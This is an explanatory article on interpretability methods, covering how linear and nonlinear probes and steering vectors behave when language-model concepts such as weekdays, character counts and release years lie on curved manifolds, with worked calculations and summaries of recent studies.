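# Probing and Steering Concepts That Lie on Curves: What Decoding Shows and What Only Intervention Can Show

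## What are probes, steering vectors and curved concepts?

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Interpretability research studies what these activations represent. Two of its basic tools are probing, which trains a small separate model to read a piece of information from the activations, and steering, which changes the activations to change what the language model does. Researchers often use the two together, finding a concept with a probe and then changing it by steering. This has worked well for concepts with two values, such as positive and negative sentiment. It is much less reliable for concepts with many ordered values, such as days of the week, because the activations for those values often lie along a curve.

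### One prompt, layer by layer

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave language models the prompt "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The correct continuation is "Wednesday". A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, called its embedding. A stack of layers, about thirty in models of this size, then revises the vectors one layer at a time. Each token position therefore has one vector at each layer, a list of a few thousand numbers. This vector is called the activation at that layer and position, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. For example, the activation at "Monday" after layer 5 is one point, and the activation at "is" after layer 20 is another.

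In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer adds to the activation and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation:

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the activation that enters the layer. Attn is the attention module, which carries information between token positions, and MLP is a small network that transforms the activation at each position separately. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the embedding plus everything the components have added so far.

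The weekday prompt shows why the position and layer of an intervention both matter. The starting day appears at the token "Monday", but the model produces its answer at the last token, "is", so attention must move information about the day from one to the other. Engels and colleagues found that this happens in layers 15 to 17. Changing the activation at "Monday" after those layers has little effect on the answer, even if the change itself is well chosen.

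### Reading an activation

To build a probe, a researcher collects activations from many inputs whose concept value is known and fits a model that predicts the value from the activation. The network's own weights stay as they are. A linear probe is the simplest case:

ẑ = w · h + b

The prediction ẑ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, with weights w, plus a constant b. The researcher chooses w and b to minimize the squared errors on the training inputs, then tests the probe on inputs not used for training. The probe measures how far an activation lies along the direction w. Moving an activation at right angles to w doesn't change the prediction, so two activations can be far apart and still give the same prediction. For a concept with labels instead of numbers, such as parts of speech, a linear probe computes one weighted sum per label and picks the label with the largest sum.

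The usual score for a numerical probe is R squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always guessing the mean, z̄. Modell (2026) explains in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* that perfect predictions score one, guessing the mean scores zero, and anything worse scores below zero. An R² of 0.9 means that the probe's total squared error is a tenth of what guessing the mean would give.

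### Changing an activation

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv while the network is running. The steering vector v is the same for every input, and the number α sets the steering strength. A common way to compute v is to take the centroid (average activation) of inputs with one concept value and subtract the centroid of inputs with another. If m₁ is the centroid for Monday and m₂ the centroid for Thursday, then m₁ + t(m₂ − m₁) moves in a straight line from m₁ to m₂ as t goes from zero to one. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats interpolating between centroids and adding a scaled vector as one method, linear steering.

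Another shortcut is to use the probe's weights w as the steering vector. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes this as the standard approach and points out that it mixes two kinds of object, since w is an operation performed on activations, while a steering vector is a displacement between them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the difference precise. Suppose we re-express every activation in new coordinates by multiplying it by an invertible matrix A. A displacement v then becomes Av, but the probe weights must become the inverse transpose of A times w to give the same readings. Because v and w are lists of the same length, a computer can still add them without raising an error.

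Suppose a network stores a concept value z and an unrelated quantity n as h = (z, z + n). A probe with weights w = (1, 0) reads z perfectly. But raising z by one while leaving n alone requires adding (1, 1). Adding w instead gives (z + 1, z + n), which raises z by one and lowers n by one. The probe reads only z, so it can't detect the change in n. Even in flat space, then, the direction that reads a concept can differ from the direction that changes only that concept.

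Two other interventions serve mainly as tests. Patching runs the network on one input and replaces an activation with the one from another input. Suppose we replace the activation at "Monday" with the one at "Thursday" from an otherwise identical prompt. If the answer changes from "Wednesday" to "Saturday", the patched activation carried information about the day. A narrower version replaces only the part of the activation inside a chosen subspace, which is a flat region such as a line or plane. If h is the original activation, h₂ is the second input's activation, and P is projection onto the subspace, then the patched activation is h + P(h₂ − h). The replacement can also be a centroid or a point that the researcher computes for the desired value.

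Ablation removes information without replacing it. Zero ablation subtracts the part of h in the subspace, giving h − Ph, while average ablation sets that part to its mean over many inputs. If the network's behaviour stays the same, either the network did not need the removed information or it had another copy elsewhere.

### Three meanings of "linear"

An assumption called the linear representation hypothesis links probing to steering. In Barez and colleagues' formulation, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, projecting an activation onto that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes behaviour accordingly. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman".

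Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools. In the strong version, all features that networks use are linear directions; in the weak version, some are. Weekdays represented on a circle count against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute by example, because a defender can reply that the feature in question isn't one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues propose making the claim testable by specifying one model, one place in the network, one feature and one dataset, and by stating whether the claim concerns how a representation forms or whether the network uses it.

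Even for one feature in one model, "linear" can mean different things, and three claims often run together:

- **Linear readability:** some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicts the concept value.
- **A linear subspace:** as the concept value changes, the centroids move only within a flat region of few dimensions.
- **A single line:** the centroids lie in order along one straight line, so that one direction carries the value.

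An idealised week separates the last two. Number the days from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday and place their centroids at

c + r cos(2πk/7) u₁ + r sin(2πk/7) u₂

where c is the centre of a circle, r its radius, and u₁ and u₂ are two perpendicular directions of length one. All seven points lie in the plane through c that u₁ and u₂ span, so the subspace claim holds with two dimensions. The single-line claim fails, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Whether the concept is linearly readable depends on which quantity the probe has to predict. Weighted sums recover the cosine and the sine exactly, but they cannot recover the day number exactly, since it drops from 6 to 0 between two neighbours on the circle.

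Disagreement about whether such a circle is "linear" is therefore partly about words. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that an influential earlier definition had conflated features being one-dimensional with features behaving linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the mathematical property deeper. It requires that features combine by addition and that scaling represents a feature's intensity, and a multi-dimensional feature can meet both conditions. Engels and colleagues accept this, calling their weekday circles linear in that a low-dimensional subspace contains them, and non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. For steering, it matters whether a concept lies along a single line, because a fixed vector can only push along a line.

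### Concepts that lie on curves

As a concept's value changes, the centroids trace a path called the concept curve. When two quantities vary, such as latitude and longitude, the path becomes a surface. The technical term for both is "representation manifold". Three examples recur in the experiments. The first is weekdays, a cyclic concept whose seven values lie in order around a loop. The second is character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break to predict the next break. The third is release years. Modell fitted curves to the activations of Llama 2-7b for the titles of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020.

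Such a curve has both an intrinsic dimension and a subspace dimension. The intrinsic dimension is how many numbers are needed to locate a point on the curve. It is one for all three examples, where the number is a position in the week, a count or a year. The subspace dimension is the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. A coiled telephone cord has intrinsic dimension one, because one number gives the position along the cord, but subspace dimension three, because the coil extends in three dimensions. The weekday circle has subspace dimension two.

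For character counts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the averages. If the averages lay on a straight line, one dimension would capture all of it. A stricter threshold would require more than six dimensions, but small changes to the threshold would not reduce the number to one.

### From a working probe to control

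A linear probe can predict a concept well even when the concept is not a single direction in activation space. For example, a linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the average activations for each count follow a twisting curve. Even if a concept is a direction, adding that direction to an activation may not control the concept. Showing that it does requires evidence about what the rest of the network does with the altered activation.

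The case for steering does not require the hypothesis to hold everywhere. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which presents steering as a way to adapt models, assumes only that approximately linear structure is stable and widespread enough for interventions to work, and it cites successes across a range of concepts, models and tasks. This is reasonable, but much of the supporting evidence comes from contrasts between two states, such as refusing a request and complying with it. The centroids of two states always lie on a straight line, whatever the shape of the representation around them. Detecting curvature requires three or more values, so success with refusal gives little reason to expect success with weekdays.

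Researchers knew well before the work on curves that reading a property from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe reflects the network or has just learned the task. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task that gave each word a random label, which a probe can only solve by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, while a probe made from a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8. The nonlinear probe was only slightly more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its score was weaker evidence about ELMo.

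A probe that passes this check may still have found something the network ignores. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributed this problem to the procedure, because the probe is trained separately from the network and the network's own task plays no further part once the activations have been collected. The intervention studies in Belinkov's review had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust activations and improved the network's performance on test sentences for agreement, which suggests that the probe had found something the network used. Elazar and colleagues projected properties such as part of speech out of the activations and found that removing a property that a probe could decode accurately did not necessarily make language modelling much worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly recommends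 using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

Curvature adds a difficulty that this older debate did not cover. Even if a network uses the day of the week in exactly the plane that a probe has found, adding a fixed vector can still move different starting days to the wrong places. This is because the step from Monday to Tuesday on the circle points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

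## Why can a linear probe succeed when the concept lies on a curve?

A linear probe needs only one direction along which the concept's values have roughly the right order and spacing. Many curves have such a direction. Half a circle is the simplest example, and we can calculate it by hand.

### From half a circle to a whole one

Let a concept value z vary evenly between 0 and π, and suppose that a network places it at the point

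h = (cos z, sin z)

As z grows, the point travels from (1, 0) over the top of the circle to (−1, 0). A linear probe predicts z with a weighted sum, a + b cos z + c sin z. The second coordinate doesn't help. It rises and then falls symmetrically about the midpoint, so it has no correlation with z, and the best c is zero. The best a is the mean of z, which is π/2. The best b is the covariance of z and cos z divided by the variance of cos z. The covariance is −2/π and the variance is 1/2, so b is −4/π and the probe is

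ẑ = π/2 − 1.273 cos z

This prediction accounts for a variance of 8/π² (the squared covariance divided by the variance of cos z). The variance of z itself is π²/12. Dividing one by the other gives

R² = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

The score is high because the horizontal coordinate of a half circle falls almost steadily as z rises, except near the ends, where it hardly changes. A researcher who saw only this score could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network stores z along a line. At z = 0 the probe predicts 0.30 instead of 0, and moving z from 0 to 0.2 raises its prediction by only 0.025. These errors near the ends barely lower R² because it averages over the whole range.

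The best probe and its R² don't depend on the vertical coordinate. They would be the same if the network stored 100 sin z instead of sin z, which would stretch the half circle into a tall arch, or stored zero, which would flatten it into a straight line.

Closing the curve changes the picture. Take the idealised week again, with the label k running from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Least squares gives

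k̂ = 3 − cos(2πk/7) − 2.077 sin(2πk/7)

with an R² of only 0.66. The probe reads Monday as 2.0, between Wednesday at 1.2 and Thursday at 3.0, and it reads Sunday as 4.0, before Friday at 4.8. The trouble is that the label drops from 6 to 0 between two neighbours on the circle, and a weighted sum cannot reproduce such a jump while keeping the other steps small. The representation itself is in perfect order. All seven days are distinct, and a multi-dimensional probe for the sine and cosine would read them without error.

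The R² of a linear probe measures how closely one projection of the curve follows the label the researcher chose. It depends on the label as much as on the curve, and it gives no information about the other dimensions.

The same reasoning applies to curves and surfaces of any shape. If h(s) is the position on a curve after travelling a distance s along it, the probe's reading is w · h(s) plus a constant, and the second derivative of the reading is w · h″(s). The reading of a probe with constant weights therefore bends wherever the curve bends towards or away from w. This inherited bend improves the fit if the label bends in the same way, and otherwise makes it worse. Lutterbach, Hoy and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation*, measured this effect in the activations of five image networks for 86,471 galaxies. They trained linear probes to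 predict properties such as brightness and redshift, then compared each probe, in the neighbourhoods of 512 galaxies, with a version that lacked the bend due to the surface's shape. Keeping the bend gave the better local fit in 79 to 99 per cent of neighbourhoods, depending on the network and the property. Correcting the weights separately in each neighbourhood raised the local R² by at most 0.01, and less than half of that gain came from curvature. Curvature did little harm to the fit because training by least squares had already produced weights that made the reading bend mostly as the label did.

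### Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest case in a language model is the character count that Gurnee and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model receives tokens without the page layout, so to predict line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, it must count the characters in the current line, infer the permitted width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In their main example, the text is wrapped at about 50 characters, and a 42-character line ends with "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word, "aluminum", does not fit, so the correct next token is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which fits.

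They stripped the newlines from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Although this score looks almost perfect, it would correspond to a typical error of about five characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. That is the difference in length between "tin" and "aluminum", which can matter for the task.

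The averages for the 150 counts nevertheless follow the twisting curve described earlier. Its six main directions come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most. In the first three, the curve resembles a helix, and in the next three it twists in a more complicated way. An ideal helix shows how a linear probe can still work well on such a curve. The helix's height rises steadily along its length, so a weighted sum that gives the height recovers the position exactly, even if the coil is so wide that height contributes only a small part of the variance.

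Gurnee and colleagues explain why a network would learn such a shape for a simple count as a compromise between resolution and space. On a straight line, neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so 150 counts need a very long line. Long activations are a problem in a transformer because it repeatedly rescales them, which squeezes the far end of the line together. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions can be long while staying close to the origin.

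A small calculation shows the gain. Place 150 values at angles θ around a circle of radius one, and neighbours are 0.042 apart. Now place them instead at

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3

Every point is still at distance one from the origin, but neighbours are now 0.090 apart, more than twice as far as before. This wider spacing comes with a ripple in how similar distant values are. As two values move apart, the cosine of the angle between their vectors falls from one to about −0.44, climbs back to about zero and then falls again. The average activations in Haiku have a similar pattern, in which similarity turns negative with distance and then positive again. The researchers also obtained the pattern when they compressed an idealised set of points, each similar only to its neighbours, from 150 dimensions into five.

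Ripples also make the concept easier for a linear probe to read. On the plain circle, the best linear prediction of the angle from 0 to 2π has an R² of 0.61. On the six-dimensional curve, the R² rises to 0.83 because the probe can add waves of three frequencies to approximate the label. A more contorted curve can therefore give a higher R², so a high R² is not evidence that the curve is nearly straight.

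The model also uses the dimensions that the probe does not read. To detect when a line is about to end, some attention heads compare the character count with the line width. Each head multiplies the two representations by its weights, which rotates one curve relative to the other. In the residual stream, the probe directions for a count and a matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's transformation, the similarity approaches one when the count is slightly below the width, so the head responds strongly as the line fills up. This comparison requires more than one dimension. If each quantity lay on a single line, the head could only multiply one number by the other, and the product would grow steadily without peaking where the two match.

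Gurnee and colleagues tested the count subspace with two interventions. In the first, they zero-ablated the subspace at one early layer, did the same to a random subspace of equal dimension for comparison, and measured the loss, which is high when the model gives little probability to the true next token. Removing the count subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. This selectivity matters because a subspace found by averaging can also hold unrelated information, and removing that would have harmed other predictions too.

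The other intervention replaced one count with another in the "aluminum" example. If m₄₂ is the average activation for the true count of 42, m_c the average for a substitute count c, and P the projection onto the six-dimensional subspace, the altered activation is

h + P(m_c − m₄₂)

They applied the change at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, shifting the earlier token's count to match. Changing these six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The experiment shows that the model uses position on the curve, but not that one fixed vector could control the count, since the vector m_c − m₄₂ differs for each substitute count. Neither intervention tested the single direction that the linear probe had found.

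The researchers first tried to understand the task by probing and patching alone, starting with one-dimensional linear regression, but the probes helped little. They later concluded that they had been training probes for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly, such as a mix of the position in the line and the line width. They had not known to separate the two, and had not expected the width to appear only at newline tokens. They made progress with sparse features, which are directions that a separate algorithm extracts from activations without being given a target quantity. Ten of these features each responded to a limited range of counts, and together they traced out the curve. A regression can score well on any quantity that correlates with what the network represents, so a good score does not confirm that the researcher picked the right quantity.

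T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) later found evidence of the curve in other models by repeating the probing on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. At the best layer, linear probes reached an R² of 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B. Three dimensions accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variance among the averages in these models, and the curve completed a turn about every 155 characters, so each line covered almost a full turn. However, a probe's score can be only loosely related to behaviour. Pythia-160m and the larger Pythia-410m had similar probe R² values, 0.74 and 0.72, but predicted 36 and 64 per cent of newlines correctly.

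Two other studies intervened on the activations, which T-Tech did not do. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines. Ablating the count subspace had no effect early in training, but it did increasing damage as the curve took shape. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained a small set of added weights in Llama-3.1-8B to move the activations for each count towards an ideal helix, with no training on line breaks. The average error in the position of a break fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the breaks reduced it to 4.6. This is good evidence that the shape matters, though the added weights may also have changed activations outside the helix.

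### Predicting the activation from the concept

If a linear probe gives no information about the other dimensions, an obvious remedy is to run the prediction backwards. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, propose doing this as a routine check. The usual score, which they call forward R², measures how well a weighted sum of the activation predicts the concept. Reverse R² measures how well a linear function of the concept predicts the whole activation:

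R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − m‖² / E‖h − E h‖²

Here E denotes the average over inputs, and W and m are the weights and constant that minimise the error. The denominator is the total variance of the activation, so reverse R² is the share of that variance explained by a linear function of the concept. It is close to one only if the concept accounts for nearly all of the variance and its relationship to the activation is nearly linear.

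On the half circle, z linearly predicts 98.6 per cent of the variance in the horizontal coordinate, which is 0.5, and none of the variance in the vertical coordinate, which is 0.095. Reverse R² is therefore about 0.83, noticeably lower than the forward score. For the seven-day circle, reverse R² is 0.33.

Such values need to be compared with a ceiling, because a single number can only predict movement along a single line. Even a perfectly isolated concept can't account for more variance than the activation has in its most variable direction. Kutluozen and colleagues derive the general ceiling for r independent concept values, which is the share of the variance in the r most variable directions. They recommend reporting the reverse score both on its own and as a fraction of the ceiling. The half circle shows why both are needed. Its ceiling is 0.84, so its score is 98.6 per cent of the maximum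 even though the curve turns through 180 degrees.

They first tried the test on simulated networks where they knew the answer. The concept was a pair of numbers drawn from a square. A fixed random transformation turned each pair into 256 cosine waves, and a small network processed the result. One version kept its random initial weights. Two others learned to report the pair through a linear readout, one with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table gives their scores at a width of 1,024, with the two worked examples for comparison.

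| Representation | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Half circle | 0.986 | 0.83 |
| Seven-day circle, labels 0 to 6 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Trained network, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained network, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network | 1.00 | about 0.2 |

The forward score does not distinguish the untrained network from the trained ones. A linear probe could read the pair almost perfectly from a network with random weights once its width reached about 100. As with the ripples, this is because each random unit computes a different curved function of the input, and with enough units some weighted sum will approximate almost any smooth quantity. Hewitt and Liang's control task guards against probes powerful enough to memorise. It would not catch this problem, because the probe here is as simple as possible and the activations supply the curved functions.

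Weight decay mattered because a readout needs large weights to amplify a direction in which activations hardly vary. Penalising large weights therefore pushes the network to store the pair in the directions that vary most. Without weight decay, the trained network output the pair equally well but kept about a fifth of its variance elsewhere.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested vision models on 10,000 drawn scenes in each of two visual styles, with the positions of people and animals as the concepts. For DINOv3, a widely used image model, the forward score averaged 0.88 and the reverse score 0.18. An untrained copy had a forward score of 0.33, or 0.66 after they tuned the probe's penalty on large weights, and a reverse score of 0.02. Training had organised the activations around position, but in one of the styles the reverse score was still only 35 per cent of its ceiling. Across three sizes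 of DINOv3, the forward score rose from 0.86 to 0.91 with size while the reverse score fell from 0.26 to 0.17, so the positions were easier to decode in larger models but accounted for a smaller share of the activation.

A reverse score may be low because the activation contains a great deal besides the concept, as expected of any general-purpose model, or because it encodes the concept faithfully along a curve, as with the circle of weekdays. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not distinguish these cases. It would help to add a second prediction of each activation, using the centroid for its concept value instead of a linear function of the value. The centroids follow the curve, so the variance they explain beyond the linear prediction is due to bending, and the variance they leave unexplained is unrelated to the concept's average position. On the half circle, the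 centroids explain all the variance and the linear function explains 83 per cent, so bending accounts for 17 per cent. The study covers only vision models, and how language models would score is still unknown.

### When curvature does defeat a linear probe

The weekday circle defeats a linear probe because its label jumps between neighbours. Curvature can also cause failure with just two classes and no jump, by bringing points that are far apart along the curve close together in space. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, prove a limit of this kind in a study of probes that detect demographic attributes in text. On a sphere of curvature κ, which has radius 1/√κ, take two points separated by a distance r along the surface. The straight line between them, called the chord, has length

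c = (2/√κ) sin(√κ r/2)

When the distance r along the surface is small, the chord between the two points is nearly as long as the arc. As r increases, the chord grows more slowly than the arc and never exceeds the diameter, 2/√κ. The difference between a probe's readings at the two points is w · (h₁ − h₂), which is at most the length of w times the chord. Once the points are on opposite sides, extra distance along the surface therefore cannot raise this limit.

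To turn this into a limit on accuracy, Hai and Li treat each class as a small noisy cluster around its point. They score the probe by AUC, the chance that a random member of one class gets a higher reading than a random member of the other; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To a good approximation, the best linear probe has

AUC = Φ(c / (√2 σ))

where σ is the amount of noise along the chord and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Substituting the diameter for c gives the highest value that any separation can achieve. If the noise equals the sphere's radius, the cap is 0.92. If the noise is a third of the radius, the cap is above 0.9999 and has no practical effect. Strong curvature alone does not defeat the probe; the sphere must also be small compared with the noise.

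On synthetic spheres, the formula matched the measured AUC to within 0.013. One of these tests suggests that linearity isn't always the cause of the loss. With κ = 4 and r = 1.5, the two classes were almost opposite each other on a sphere of radius 0.5, and the linear probe scored 0.933. A detector that was given the exact sphere and measured distances along its surface scored 0.934. The noise pushed points in every direction, including off the sphere, and destroyed the information that a curved measurement could have recovered. The theorem predicts a larger gap between linear and curved detectors, but it assumes noise that stays within the surface.

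Hai and Li found no sign of the cap in real language models. They tested six models on gender, race, religion and age, and when every text contained an explicit marker, linear probes reached an AUC of 1.000 for all 24 pairs of model and concept. They could estimate curvature there only roughly, so the theorem explains a possible failure without predicting when it will occur.

A concept with many ordered values reaches the limit sooner than one with two, because all its values must fit within the same diameter. On the six-dimensional curve above, neighbouring values are 0.090 apart. But the whole curve fits inside a sphere of diameter 2, so along any single direction that keeps the 150 values in order, the average gap is at most 2/149, or 0.013. With noise of 0.03, neighbours would still be fairly distinct on the curve but thoroughly mixed in a linear probe's output. R² would barely fall,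 because it compares the errors with the spread of all 150 values.

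## What do multi-dimensional and nonlinear probes find, and what do they leave open?

A linear probe with one output flattens a curve onto a line. A researcher can recover more of the curve by giving the linear probe several outputs, so that it reads several directions at once, or by using a nonlinear probe, which computes a curved function of the activation. But the extra flexibility also makes it easier to fit patterns that the network doesn't have, especially when the concept has only a few values.

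### Reading an angle

The circular probe of Engels and colleagues predicts the cosine and sine of a day's angle instead of the day's number. The target for day k is

t(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

An activation has thousands of coordinates and there are only 49 weekday prompts, so they first used principal component analysis to reduce each activation h to five coordinates, written Wh. They then fitted a matrix P with two rows, one per output, by minimising

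Σ ‖PWh − t(k)‖²

over the prompts. For a new activation, the two outputs give a point in a plane. Dividing the angle of this point by 2π/7 and rounding gives the predicted day.

Sunday and Monday are now neighbours in the target as well as in the activations, which removes the jump that limited the single-output probe to an R² of 0.66. But both outputs are still weighted sums, so a perfect score shows only that the centroids lie on a circle in some two-dimensional linear projection. The probe would also score perfectly on the six-dimensional curve described earlier, with its waves of three frequencies, because the curve's first two coordinates trace a circle, even though the probe would miss the other four.

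### Learning the shape from the data

A circular probe assumes that a concept lies on a circle. We don't know in advance what shape the release years of songs and films form, so Modell's Manifold Probe learns it from the activations in two steps.

The first step finds functions of the concept value that a weighted sum can read. Among smooth functions f with mean zero and variance one, it selects the function f₁, together with weights and a constant, that minimises

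E[(f(z) − w · h − b)²]

The condition on the variance rules out f = 0, which would otherwise give zero error. The minimum error then equals 1 − R², so f₁ is the function of the concept with the highest R². The procedure next finds f₂, the function with the highest R² among those uncorrelated with f₁, and continues in the same way. Penalties on sharp bends in f and on large weights limit overfitting.

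The second step finds the direction in which the activation moves as each function changes. Regressing the activation on f_k gives this direction, u_k, and adding up the contributions gives the curve:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

Here φ(z) is the displacement from the average activation to the point on the curve for z. The method uses separate vectors for reading the concept (the weights w_k) and for encoding it (the directions u_k), whereas steering with probe weights uses reading vectors as if they were encoding vectors.

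The benefit is clear on the half circle, where an ordinary linear probe reads z with an R² of 0.986, but cos z and sin z can both be read with an R² of one. The Manifold Probe would return these two functions, up to a shift and a rotation, and rebuild the half circle from them. If the concept lay on a straight line instead, z would be the only readable function, and the search for a second would end at an R² of zero.

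The method assumes that everything else in the activation varies independently of the concept and adds to the concept's contribution. This assumption fits release years poorly, because a typical song from 1955 differs from one from 2015 in genre and style as well as in date. The fitted curve will include those differences too.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using the activations at the last token of 29,503 titles released between 1950 and 2020 and of 17,381 US place names. Half of each set was used for testing. For the titles, the most readable function was almost exactly the year, and its R² closely tracked that of an ordinary regression on the year at every layer. Gurnee and Tegmark had earlier taken such regressions as evidence that language models represent time linearly. Those regressions recover the year but miss the other readable functions. After a rotation to make them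 easier to interpret, the top five functions separated the decades, with test R² values of 0.34 to 0.44 at layer 16. For the places, the most readable function had a higher R² than latitude or longitude. After a similar rotation, many of the 32 leading functions responded mainly to individual states.

To find out whether the model uses the year curve, Modell took 1,400 works from the test set, 200 from each decade, and prompted the model to complete their release years. Each intervention had a target year z and replaced the activation at the last token of the title with

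h + 100 φ(z)

where φ came from a three-dimensional fit at that layer. With 32 layers and 70 target years, this made 2,240 interventions per work. The measure of success was the probability that the model gave a year within two years of the target. It peaked at layers 8 and 14, depending on the decade of the work, fell sharply after layer 15, and was no higher than without steering from layer 20 on. It also varied considerably with the target year. Except when steered towards the 1950s, the model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year.

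These results show that the model responds to the fitted displacements, but they are weaker evidence that the shape of the curve matters. For a given layer and target year, every work receives the same vector. Since φ(z) is the full displacement from the average to year z, multiplying it by 100 sends the activation far beyond the curve. This outweighs the original year instead of moving the activation along the curve to a new one. Modell compared the curve with the single year direction only on R² and did not steer with that direction, so it is unknown whether the extra dimensions improved the steering.

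### The probe gap

A small neural network can also serve as a probe, and higher accuracy than a linear readout might suggest curvature. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compares the two to diagnose why steering fails. The linear readout, which needs no training, applies the model's output head to an earlier layer's activation. The head normally turns the last layer's activation into a score for every possible next token. Linear accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct token scores highest. For the nonlinear probe, a network with 512 hidden units adds a learned correction to the activation before the same output head is applied. The probe gap is the accuracy with the correction minus the accuracy without it. Billa interprets a large gap as nonlinear encoding, in which case steering by adding a vector is unlikely to work.

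In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, Billa measured the gap for five kinds of prompt. It was smallest, at 0.135, for word transformations such as "The opposite of hot is", and largest for geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", where the correction raised accuracy from 0.280 to 1.000. Geography was also the hardest to steer, but Billa reports no correlation between the gap and the effect of steering. Two tables in the study give different steering effects for the five kinds of prompt, and their rank correlations with the gap are −0.4 and −0.9. Both signs fit the prediction, but five cases are too few to establish it.

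There is much better evidence that linear accuracy alone predicts the steering effect. Across 24 concepts with two values each, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. The gap between linear accuracy and accuracy with the correction may add little to that prediction. For arithmetic prompts, the gap shrank between layers 18 and 23 almost entirely because linear accuracy rose from zero to 0.69, while accuracy with the correction only went from 0.88 to 0.89.

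The gap also doesn't measure curvature. The output head reads fixed directions, so a concept stored along a straight line scores zero if that line points in a direction the head doesn't read. The small network can rotate the line into one the head does read. A linear map is enough to do this, so the gap can be large without any curvature. Consistent with this, a linear probe that Billa trained separately reached more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, including early layers where the output head read nothing and steering had no effect. A better test of curvature would compare the small network with a linear probe trained on the same target.

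### Why seven points fit almost any circle

Even the circular probe, which is linear until its last step, can be flexible enough to place the seven weekdays on a circle in any order, including Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday. Once their mean is subtracted, the seven weekday centroids span at most six dimensions. In any order, the seven cosine targets sum to zero, as do the seven sine targets, so each set is a vector in the six-dimensional space of seven-number lists that sum to zero. A probe with access to all six dimensions of the centroids can produce any list in that space, so it can fit the targets for any order.

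Reducing the activations to five dimensions barely helps. If the centroids are random, the five dimensions have a random orientation relative to the targets. A vector in six dimensions keeps on average 5/6 of its squared length when projected onto a random five, and this share is the R². For n values and k dimensions, with k less than n, the expected R² for an arbitrary order is

k / (n − 1)

| Number of concept values | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
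|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (weekdays) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 12 (months) | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 150 (character counts) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

For seven days and five dimensions, the R² cannot fall below 0.5, because the one missing dimension can account for at most half of the total variance. About one in five random orders scores above 0.95. The calculation assumes that all activations for a day coincide with their centroid. Scatter within a day lowers the score for both the true order and the shuffled ones.

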